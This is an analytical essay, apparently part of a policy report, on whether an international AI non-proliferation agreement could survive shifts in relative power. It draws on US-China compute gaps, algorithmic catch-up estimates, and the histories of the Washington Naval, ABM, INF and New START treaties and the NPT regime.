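Whether the leader can extend its advantage depends partly on its supply of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. It also counted machines by location, which understates what Chinese companies can use because they also rent chips in other Asian countries.

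China's own chip production was small at that point. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Because the field adds capacity so quickly, both figures are better evidence that the American lead was large in 2025 than of how large it is now.

Export controls are meant to preserve that lead, but their effect on models is disputed. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg figures, thinks Chinese companies are finding ways around the limits by adapting their models to domestic hardware. According to Mint, he thinks this casts doubt on how long American supremacy can last. But Reuters reported in November that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware linked the delay to tighter US rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms,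 which had left data centres elsewhere in Asia with unused capacity.

If those rules are the 16 November restrictions on remote access, they were eleven days old when the article appeared, so the projected nine-month lag is a forecast of what the controls might do. Models already on sale had finished training before the rules changed.

A follower may also lose access to the outputs of stronger models, as well as to chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on these outputs, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. The Korea Times reported that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of aggressively distilling American models. Several Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. If the agencies are right, part of China's catching up depends on access that American companies can restrict. In October,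 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation.

The present gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap under an agreement. An NPT+ regime might help China by relaxing chip controls between members, or hurt it by ending distillation.

### How cheaply a latecomer can catch up

Compute matters less if developers learn to do the same thing with less of it. The three common estimates of how fast this happens differ because they measure different things.

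*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest estimate, about 3x a year. It compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved roughly every eight months. Predicting text is a narrow measure, and it misses much of what developers now gain from further training after a model has learned to predict text.

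Ho and other researchers later put many benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of general ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. General ability includes skills such as coding and reasoning, so this estimate captures improvements that text prediction does not.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute later models need to match an earlier model's capabilities falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A follower knows that the level is possible and can copy methods, use better data and perhaps distil the leader's model. The leader has none of these shortcuts, so this figure can't be used to predict how fast the frontier will advance.

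How quickly a state can catch up depends heavily on which estimate is right. A state with a fifth of the leader's compute would need about 18 months to match what the leader can do today at 3x a year, about 11 months at 6x, and five to seven months at the catching-up estimate of 16x to 60x. The measured Chinese lag of seven or eight months is closest to the catching-up estimate. The match is rough, since a country's share of all AI chips isn't the same as the relative size of its largest training run, but it suggests that followers benefit a good deal from what leaders have already done.

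Individual cases can be more extreme. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and used an estimated 120 times as much training compute. Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4's training may have been inefficient.

Outsiders gain the most from this, and the same gains gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold. But an outsider that wants to train its own models still has to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a state outside an agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the signatories. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12. Members would have that much warning if they noticed the construction when it began.

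An outsider that does catch up may also be more dangerous than a member with the same model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state with little compute and serious security worries to spend less on safety. A regime that only partly cuts off outsiders' access could therefore do more harm than good.

### Why this isn't yet a measure of national power

These figures compare models, so they don't measure how much stronger one state is than another. A model adds to a state's power only when the government or economy uses it.

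The number of copies of a model that a country can run matters as well as the model's quality. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times the chips, it can run roughly five times as many copies on research, cyber operations or intelligence analysis. A lag measured in months doesn't count this difference, so it could understate the American advantage even if distillation and published weights keep the models close.

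Other factors favour China. Stanford's 2026 AI Index shows the United States ahead in private AI investment, at $285.9 billion, but China ahead in robots and research publications, according to Caixin Global (2026). If AI's military and economic value comes mainly through factories and machines, a country with weaker models but more robots may gain more from AI. Adoption also takes time, so an army that has reorganised around last year's model could be better off than one that has this year's model but hasn't decided how to use it.

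Nuclear weapons also limit how far an AI lead can shift the balance of power. A seven-month lead in AI models does not let the United States ignore China's nuclear forces, and so far there is little sign that AI has changed what either side could gain by war. Powell's condition concerns what states can secure by force, so a gap in test scores matters in the bargaining models only if the better AI systems could, for example, find submarines or disable command networks. The gap may therefore overstate how much power has shifted so far, and it may give little warning of a sudden shift.

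### Whether extra capability stops being worth the risk

If these shifts eventually shrink, NPT+ could be a stable arrangement. For Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether it would be enough depends on whether states still have reason to take dangerous risks as AI improves.

They compare AI with nuclear weapons after the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb an attack and still destroy the other. At that point an extra warhead added little, so the two countries could agree to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited the warheads they deployed. Non-proliferation supported this bargain, because both countries might have wanted larger arsenals if they had faced more nuclear states.

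The corresponding hope for AI is that developers will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its creators intend, for some class of systems. States with such systems would then have little reason to build riskier ones for a modest gain in ability, and keeping others from getting the technology would be enough for safety.

If the temptation never fades, NPT+ only delays the danger. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. If ten developers each build one generation a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 63%. A club that cuts the number of developers to two lowers that chance to 18%, but after fifty years the two will have built as many generations as the ten would have built in ten years, and the risk will again be 63%.

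The condition is that the value of being further ahead levels off relative to the risk of getting there. AI itself can keep improving, as warheads and missiles did after retaliation was assured, though those improvements added less security than earlier ones.

Even then, restraint may come late. Both superpowers could retaliate by around 1970, and diminishing returns from more weapons had made an agreement possible. Yet the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, and the two governments signed START only in 1991.

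A shift driven by AI is also less likely to level off than one driven by warheads, because better AI would keep benefiting hospitals, factories and the rest of the civilian economy in a way that more warheads would not. States would therefore keep developing AI even after they felt secure. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the incentive to keep developing it could persist if each advance made a first strike more attractive.

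The evidence so far gives little support to the levelling-off hypothesis. On Epoch AI's index, the top scores have risen at a steady rate since September 2024, more than twice as fast as those of models without the newer reasoning methods. But the index measures only ability, not whether the next 14 points will be worth as much as the last 14.

Automated AI research affects the value of extra capability more directly. If AI systems help to build their successors, a better system is worth more because it also brings the next one sooner. The Decoder reports that by May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers had all said their models were speeding up the companies' research. These companies are describing their own products, and a researcher who finishes the coding faster may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. The straight line on Epoch's index also shows no acceleration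 since late 2024, although automation may have been replacing other sources of progress that were slowing down.

Such a loop accelerates if each doubling of AI ability speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next doubling, and fades if the work grows faster. Suppose each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the next doubling requires 1.2 times as much work. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 9.6 and the third 7.7. If each doubling instead required twice as much work as the last, the second would take 16 months and the third 21, even though AI sped up research by the same amount. Reports that AI helps with research are therefore not enough to predict whether the loop will accelerate without an estimate of how fast the remaining problems get harder.

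### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could let a country become dominant through economic growth alone.

As in the example about lags, a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in size. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, a country one year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is always about 3% richer. But suppose AI makes growth accelerate, so that the leader's economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one, and its rival follows the same path a year later. After eight years the leader's economy is only an eighth larger than the rival's, but after 15 years it is twice as large. If the acceleration continues, it is nine times as large less than 11 months after that, even though the rival is still just one year behind.

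No real economy could follow that path for long, because factories, power stations and mines take time to build and eventually run short of materials. For the argument to work, growth only has to keep accelerating until the leader is far ahead. But nobody has observed AI-driven growth of this kind, and the arithmetic can't show that it will happen.

The assumption that the rival stays a year behind is also doubtful. Followers in AI have caught up quickly by copying, and a country in the middle of an economic explosion would give them much to copy. It would also need minerals, land and equipment from abroad, which would give other states bargaining power. The leader could try to prevent copying by keeping its best systems at home, but it would then lose some of the gains from trade. And if the explosion depends more on robots and factories than on models, China might be the country that outgrows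 the others.

If Davidson is right, the levelling-off condition fails, because the advantage of being ahead would grow fastest near the end. The other members would have the most to fear from the leader when they had the least time to renegotiate. The leader would not have to cheat to gain this advantage, because NPT+ restricts who may hold advanced AI and how members may use it, but not how fast a member's economy may grow.

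## What happened to arms treaties when their members' relative power changed

No AI agreement has yet had to survive a change in its members' relative power, but arms treaties have. Four of them limited the strongest states of their day: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010. All four have ended. The state that left had sometimes gained power and sometimes lost it, and the causes are harder to separate than in the bargaining models.

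### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the early 1920s battleships were the main measure of naval power, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more of them than they could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many ships and cap the rest. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (FCDO, 1924). Japan's limit was 60% of the American or British limit.

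These shares roughly followed the sizes of the existing fleets. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes the final compromise over new ships, in which Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States finished two more, and Britain gained the right to build two. Nobody would start any other battleships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70% as strong as America's. Its planners assumed that an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific to attack, and they calculated that Japan could beat it near home at 70% but not at 60%. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led Japan's delegation, accepted 60% because he thought Japan could not afford an arms race against a much richer country. In return, the Americans and British promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

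Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, ruled out replacement battleships until the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It also limited smaller warships, and it enraged the opponents of Prime Minister Hamaguchi. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations. When naval talks resumed in 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused because they had to spread their fleets over several oceans, so equal totals would have made Japan the strongest power in its own waters.

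Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Under the treaty, a copy of which is in the National Library of New Zealand, the earliest possible end was 31 December 1936, with two years' notice, so Japan left at the first opportunity. (Finke puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years from signing to expiry.)

It is debatable how far relative power had changed. Japan had more industry than in 1922 and new territory in Manchuria, but the American economy was still several times as large. The balance of power inside the Japanese government had changed more, since officers who rejected Kato's reasoning now controlled naval policy. The treaty protected Japan, the state that resented it most, because Japan could not have kept even 60% in an open race.

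The other powers tried to save part of the system. A new treaty of 1936, also in the National Library of New Zealand, kept the limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship. It also reduced the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, unless one of the Washington signatories stayed out. Japan stayed out, so the gun limit returned to 16 inches. In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

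The United States then outbuilt Japan, much as Kato had feared. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. Like the declining state in Powell's model, Japan now had a reason to fight before its chances got worse. The more immediate cause of the war was the American oil embargo, a response to Japanese expansion, so the end of the treaty doesn't fully explain the war.

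### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither could stop the other's missiles. If one had built a large defence, the other would probably have built enough warheads to overwhelm it. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two small defensive sites, which they cut to one each in 1974. The treaty also banned developing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

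The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40% over the following years. Missile defence also improved, and in 1999 an American test interceptor hit a dummy warhead in flight. By then the United States was also worried about smaller opponents such as North Korea, which had fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. According to Finke, Bush publicly justified the withdrawal by saying that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the treaty lasted only while missile defence was too poor to matter, and that the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look viable. This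 is broadly right, although the system the country later deployed could stop at most a few missiles and could not have protected it from Russia.

The immediate consequences of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were mild. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia abandoned START II, which had never come into force. But Putin and President George W. Bush had already signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, which cut deployed warheads but had no verification provisions.

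The damage was greater in the long term. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence. The dispute also affected Russia's 2025 offer to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. According to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report, Putin made the offer on the condition that the United States not disturb the balance of deterrence, in particular by building up its missile defences.

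Of the four cases, this is the closest to an NPT+ club in which one member pulls ahead. The United States left because the treaty blocked something it wanted and Russia had become too weak to impose serious consequences for leaving. Russia did not respond with force because its missiles still protected it.

START survived the same shift in power. The two countries signed it five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations, and the last three agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. START came into force in 1994 and ran its full 15 years. The weaker party wanted to get rid of missiles it could no longer afford to maintain, and the stronger party wanted them destroyed. A treaty can therefore survive a large shift in power if both parties still want what it requires.

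### Two-party limits and a third power

The INF Treaty grew out of the military balance between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both nuclear and conventional, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

China had not signed the INF Treaty, and it built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. Russia's other neighbours were acquiring them too. In 2007 Putin complained that only Russia and the United States had to go without these missiles. The two governments jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

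In 2014 the United States also publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Its legal ground was the Russian violation, but President Trump and his advisers also cited China. It is unclear whether China's missiles would have been enough to make the United States leave if Russia had complied, since the treaty still allowed it to threaten Chinese targets from ships and aircraft.

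No agreement replaced the INF Treaty. The United States tested a previously prohibited missile within three weeks of leaving the treaty, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia used a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its own declared restraint on deploying such weapons.

New START, also a two-party agreement, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States was backing Ukraine. Russia said it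 would still keep to the numerical limits. Neither party formally withdrew, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

By then China mattered much more than it had in 2010. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600. Some independent estimates for 2020 were nearer 300, so the true increase may be closer to a doubling than a tripling. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* also put China's arsenal at more than 600 in November 2026, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

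New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy 1,550 warheads each. China has 600, about two-fifths of that limit, although this figure counts its whole stockpile. As China's arsenal grows, American planners see the limit differently, because equality with Russia alone would no longer seem enough if the United States had to deter both countries at once. AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026) quotes the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, calling New START "flawed" because it left out China and some kinds of nuclear weapons.

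China's objection resembles Japan's, but its nuclear stockpile is only about 12% the size of the American or the Russian one, whereas Japan rejected a ratio of 60%. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. A three-way agreement at present levels would formalize China's inferiority, while equal limits would either let China build up or require large cuts from the other two. Russia has a similar complaint about Britain and France, whose arsenals it wants any new deal to include.

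Talks on a successor have barely begun. The Kremlin said that American and Russian officials agreed in Abu Dhabi in February 2026 that negotiations were urgent. Fakti.bg reported that American officials met the Russians in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, although China's ambassador had ruled out joining three-way negotiations. Trump had called Putin's offer of an extra year "good", but in October Moscow was still saying Washington had never answered it (An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese report).

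The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint statement, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no deadline or format for it and did not commit themselves to a treaty (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States soon, with or without China (Russian state agency Sputnik, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

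A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, but the declaration doesn't mention AI.

### The missing precedent

These and a few other cases help test the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that no great power has clearly accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon it could not replace.

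The Biological Weapons Convention is the most persuasive case. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. Great powers also had a reason to prohibit a weapon that poorer states might use to threaten them. Even so, the Soviet Union broke the convention on a large scale.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. By then the superpowers had largely lost interest in such weapons, and anyone could watch for them. The treaty also limited only deployment, which is easier to restrict than development. If a rival deploys a prohibited weapon that both countries already know how to build, the other can deploy its own fairly soon, but if the rival has secretly spent years developing one, the other has to start from the beginning. A cap on training advanced AI would be the harder kind of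 limit, because it would restrict development.

The claim depends on several conditions at once, and the treaties meet different ones.

| Treaty | What it limited | What the parties could use instead | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) | Number and size of capital ships | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft, in part | No formal provision |
| ABM (1972) | Missile defences, including some development | The threat of retaliation | Satellites and other national intelligence |
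| INF (1987) | All ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Missiles on ships, aircraft and longer-range launchers | National intelligence and inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Intrusive inspections |
| New START (2010) | Number of deployed warheads and launchers | The large arsenals they kept | National intelligence and inspections |

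The Washington treaty is the most awkward case for the claim. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of their time, and cruisers and aircraft could not yet fully replace them. Emery-Xu and colleagues record that the treaty had no verification provision. They also say the Outer Space Treaty hardly needed one because space is so easy to observe. Battleships were hard to hide too, since each took years to build in a dockyard, so outsiders could at least count them. They were worse at judging the ships' size, and foreign navies badly underestimated the *Yamato*. The treaty is therefore a partial precedent, covering only limits on quantity that foreigners could roughly check.

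New START is another partial precedent, since the United States and Russia agreed to limit nuclear weapons even though these have no obvious substitute. But they limited only how many they deployed, after extra warheads had lost much of their value, and each kept enough to destroy the other. An AI agreement would resemble New START only if every party could keep the AI systems it most needed for its security.

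The evidence on inspections is better than the paper suggests. For New START, its appendix lists only "national technical means", such as satellites, but the treaty also provided for on-site inspections, which took place until the pandemic. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors worked for 13 years outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Great powers have accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive military sites, though not yet as part of giving up a weapon they considered essential.

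It is also unclear how often states have had the chance to agree to verified limits on a technology that was both powerful and impossible to replace. Few such technologies have existed, and for most of history nobody proposed limits of this kind. If states had five real opportunities, each with a 45% chance of success, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five failed. The lack of a precedent is a reason to expect such an agreement to be difficult, but it is weak evidence that one is impossible.

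### Shifts that states accepted

Powerful states have also accepted large losses of relative power without fighting. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This kind of shift is dangerous in the models, and some Americans did call for a preventive attack. They included the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, in a 1950 speech that the White House disowned.

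The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because an attack might not have worked. In 1948 it had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. American leaders also misjudged how soon the Soviets would build a bomb, and a state that doesn't expect to lose its lead has no reason to fight to keep it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that President Harry Truman insisted the Soviets would "never" build one, even though the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that they soon would. Once the Soviets had the bomb, a preventive attack became much less appealing because war was more dangerous for the United States as well.

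Britain declined more slowly relative to the United States. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain responded with a series of concessions. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border in 1896 after American pressure, and in 1901 it gave up its right to a share in any Central American canal. Each concession was small, concerned a place far from Britain, and was unlikely to make the next American demand much harder to resist, which fits Fearon's later result about small concessions. Britain also had good reason to want the Americans as friends, because Germany was nearer and more threatening.

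Britain had insisted for generations on having the strongest navy in the world, but in the Washington treaty of 1922 it accepted equality with the United States, which could have outbuilt it. Japan came to resent the treaty, but it helped Britain accept its own decline.

These examples were peaceful, but the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four exceptions include the United States overtaking Britain and the Cold War. His count depends on which rivalries he included and how he separated one case from the next, so 12 in 16 is not a reliable estimate of the risk, but it is still a reason not to treat Britain and the United States as the normal pattern.

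### How much weight the cases can bear

Domestic politics makes it hard to say how much the balance of power affected any treaty's fate. Republican presidents were in office when the United States left the ABM and INF treaties and when New START expired, and many in their party had long disliked such agreements. In Japan, the officers who ended the Washington treaty wanted an expansionist policy that would probably have conflicted with any naval limits.

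New START allows an unusually clear comparison because two US administrations treated it differently while China's arsenal stayed about the same. During 2020 the first Trump administration refused to extend the treaty without further conditions and pressed for China to join. Two weeks after taking office in 2021, President Joe Biden extended it for the full five years with no conditions. A Democratic president might also have hesitated in 2026, however, when Russia was refusing inspections and China had hundreds more warheads.

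The INF Treaty and New START are closer to one piece of evidence than two, because the growth of Chinese power and the breakdown in relations between the United States and Russia affected both. Treaties that fail also get more study than treaties that last. START survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, but it gets much less attention than the ABM Treaty in arguments about shifting power.

The history of arms treaties rules out some simple rules, but it doesn't show how likely an AI agreement is to survive a shift in power. A large shift doesn't always destroy a treaty, because START survived one. A treaty can also fail when the actual balance has moved only a little, as the Washington treaty did. A leading state can withdraw lawfully and face few consequences at first.

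The faster forecasts of AI progress imply that the balance of power could move decisively within a year or two, which none of these treaties had to cope with. Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty almost 13 years after signing it, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty after more than 29. The INF Treaty lasted over 31 years, and New START expired nearly 16 years after its signing. In each case governments had years to see the change coming and negotiate over it, even when they failed to do so.

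## States whose power outgrows their place in the regime

The Washington Naval Treaty held Japan to 60% of the American battleship tonnage, and many Japanese officers resented that limit until their government gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Most international institutions have similar terms, such as a list of permanent members or a formula for votes. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that these terms usually follow the balance of power at the founding. This makes an institution easier to create, because the strongest states get roughly what they could have insisted on. But if the balance shifts while the terms stay the same, more and more states have reason to dispute them.

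A state that has outgrown its place in a regime can evade the rules, build a rival institution, or bargain for a better place in the existing one. What it can win by bargaining depends on what it could get by leaving and on how much the other members need it. Suppose membership on the present terms is worth 10 to a rising state, and it could get 14 by leaving. If the established members would lose 6 from its departure, they should give it the missing 4, but if they would lose only 2, they should let it go. If the rising state could get only 8 outside, its threat to leave isn't credible, so the established members can keep the terms as they are.

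### India and the date in the NPT

The NPT allows only nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear weapons, and defines them as states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified with its October 1964 test, but India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment ratified by all five nuclear-weapon states.

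India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and at first its 1974 nuclear test made its position worse. It had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group's members refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers that didn't open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India wouldn't do that, so it struggled to buy uranium for its power stations.

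By 2005 India's economy was growing fast, and the United States wanted it as a partner against a rising China. President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, and in September 2008 Washington persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA inspection, kept the other eight closed to inspectors, and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. India still isn't a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and it isn't a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the group admits members by consensus and China has led the opposition to India's application.

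India therefore got most of the practical benefits of a higher rank without formally holding it, and nobody had to reopen the treaty. This is only mildly encouraging as a model for AI, because it took 34 years from India's first nuclear test and depended on one great power wanting India's friendship. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, asked for the same terms and didn't get them.

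Critics said the US-India nuclear deal rewarded India for holding out, since countries that had given up nuclear weapons got little more from nuclear trade than India now did. Supporters replied that the deal brought more reactors under inspection, and that India had not violated the NPT because it had never signed it. No member has since left the NPT to seek a similar deal. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003, before the deal. But this is weak evidence that the deal did no harm, because few countries are big enough to expect the same treatment.

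### Outsiders, suppliers and friends

A state that nobody is ready to accommodate usually has to evade the regime, and it seldom succeeds without help. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe three sources of help. Outsiders lose economically when they are denied a technology with civilian uses, so they will work against the regime unless its members compensate them. Firms inside the regime want to sell to outsiders. The great powers, which are supposed to enforce the rules, like to share technology with their friends and overlook their friends' violations.

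CoCom shows how much sellers matter. From 1950 its members, eventually 17 of them, restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and selling a listed item required every member's consent. Even with a threat as obvious as the Soviet Union, some firms in member countries cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls suited to making quieter submarine propellers.

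CoCom closed in 1994. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, each government decides on its own exports. If one member refuses to sell a sensitive item, another can sell it and report the sale afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a non-proliferation regime may need more upkeep as the danger recedes, because sellers then find it easier to argue that the controls are pointless.

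Wassenaar also admitted Russia, the main successor to the state CoCom had been set up to contain. This made sense in 1996, but changes to the control lists need every member's agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western members found it hard to add new items and began coordinating some controls outside the arrangement, including those on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. An AI club that admits a rival gives that rival a say over later rules.

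In December 2025, though the threat had not faded, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. That share would give the government its own reason to let the sales continue.

An outsider needs only one willing seller. If each supplier country independently has a 10% chance of allowing a sale, an outsider has a 19% chance of finding a seller among two suppliers and a 47% chance among six. As long as the supply chain for advanced chips stays narrow, it is therefore a great help to an AI regime.

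The best-known case of a great power excusing a friend is American policy towards Pakistan. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. A 1985 law allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this through 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, and the next year Bush stopped certifying that Pakistan had no device.

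The NPT worked surprisingly well. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute its success to collusion between the superpowers. Each superpower might have gained from letting its own allies get nuclear weapons, but it had more to lose if the other's allies got them too. So each restrained its own allies as long as the other did the same.

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes cooperated directly to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa and told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon it. South Africa called off the test but then secretly built six bombs, so even two superpowers working together could not stop a determined outsider.

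Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this collusion would work as well among more than two great powers. Two powers each know whom to blame for a violation and can retaliate by helping their own friends. If there were five, each would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others, and an outsider turned away by one could try another.

AI still has only two leading states, which favours collusion. Vaynman returned to the idea with Tristan Volpe in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They think inspectors couldn't tell military AI from civilian AI without learning secrets that no government would reveal. They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by running them on separate hardware.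 Companies would join because members could charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of complying.

Including companies in the cartel is a sensible way to discourage them from supplying outsiders, because a firm that profits from membership has something to lose. But Vaynman and Volpe assume that the United States and China will stay roughly level and that any lead will be short or uncertain. Their cartel might not survive if one member pulled far ahead. A standard for labelling military AI would also do little to keep an outsider from growing stronger.

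### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks and failed to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). This was the third failure in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that the last conference to adopt a document was in 2010.

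On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the eight-page draft forward for adoption. He said there were difficulties with more than one section, including an important one over a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the document. Iran refused to accept this, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards.

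Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2015 the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. However, regional issues may be hard to keep out, because in all three disputes a nuclear-weapon state was protecting its own conduct or a friend, which is the behaviour Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about.

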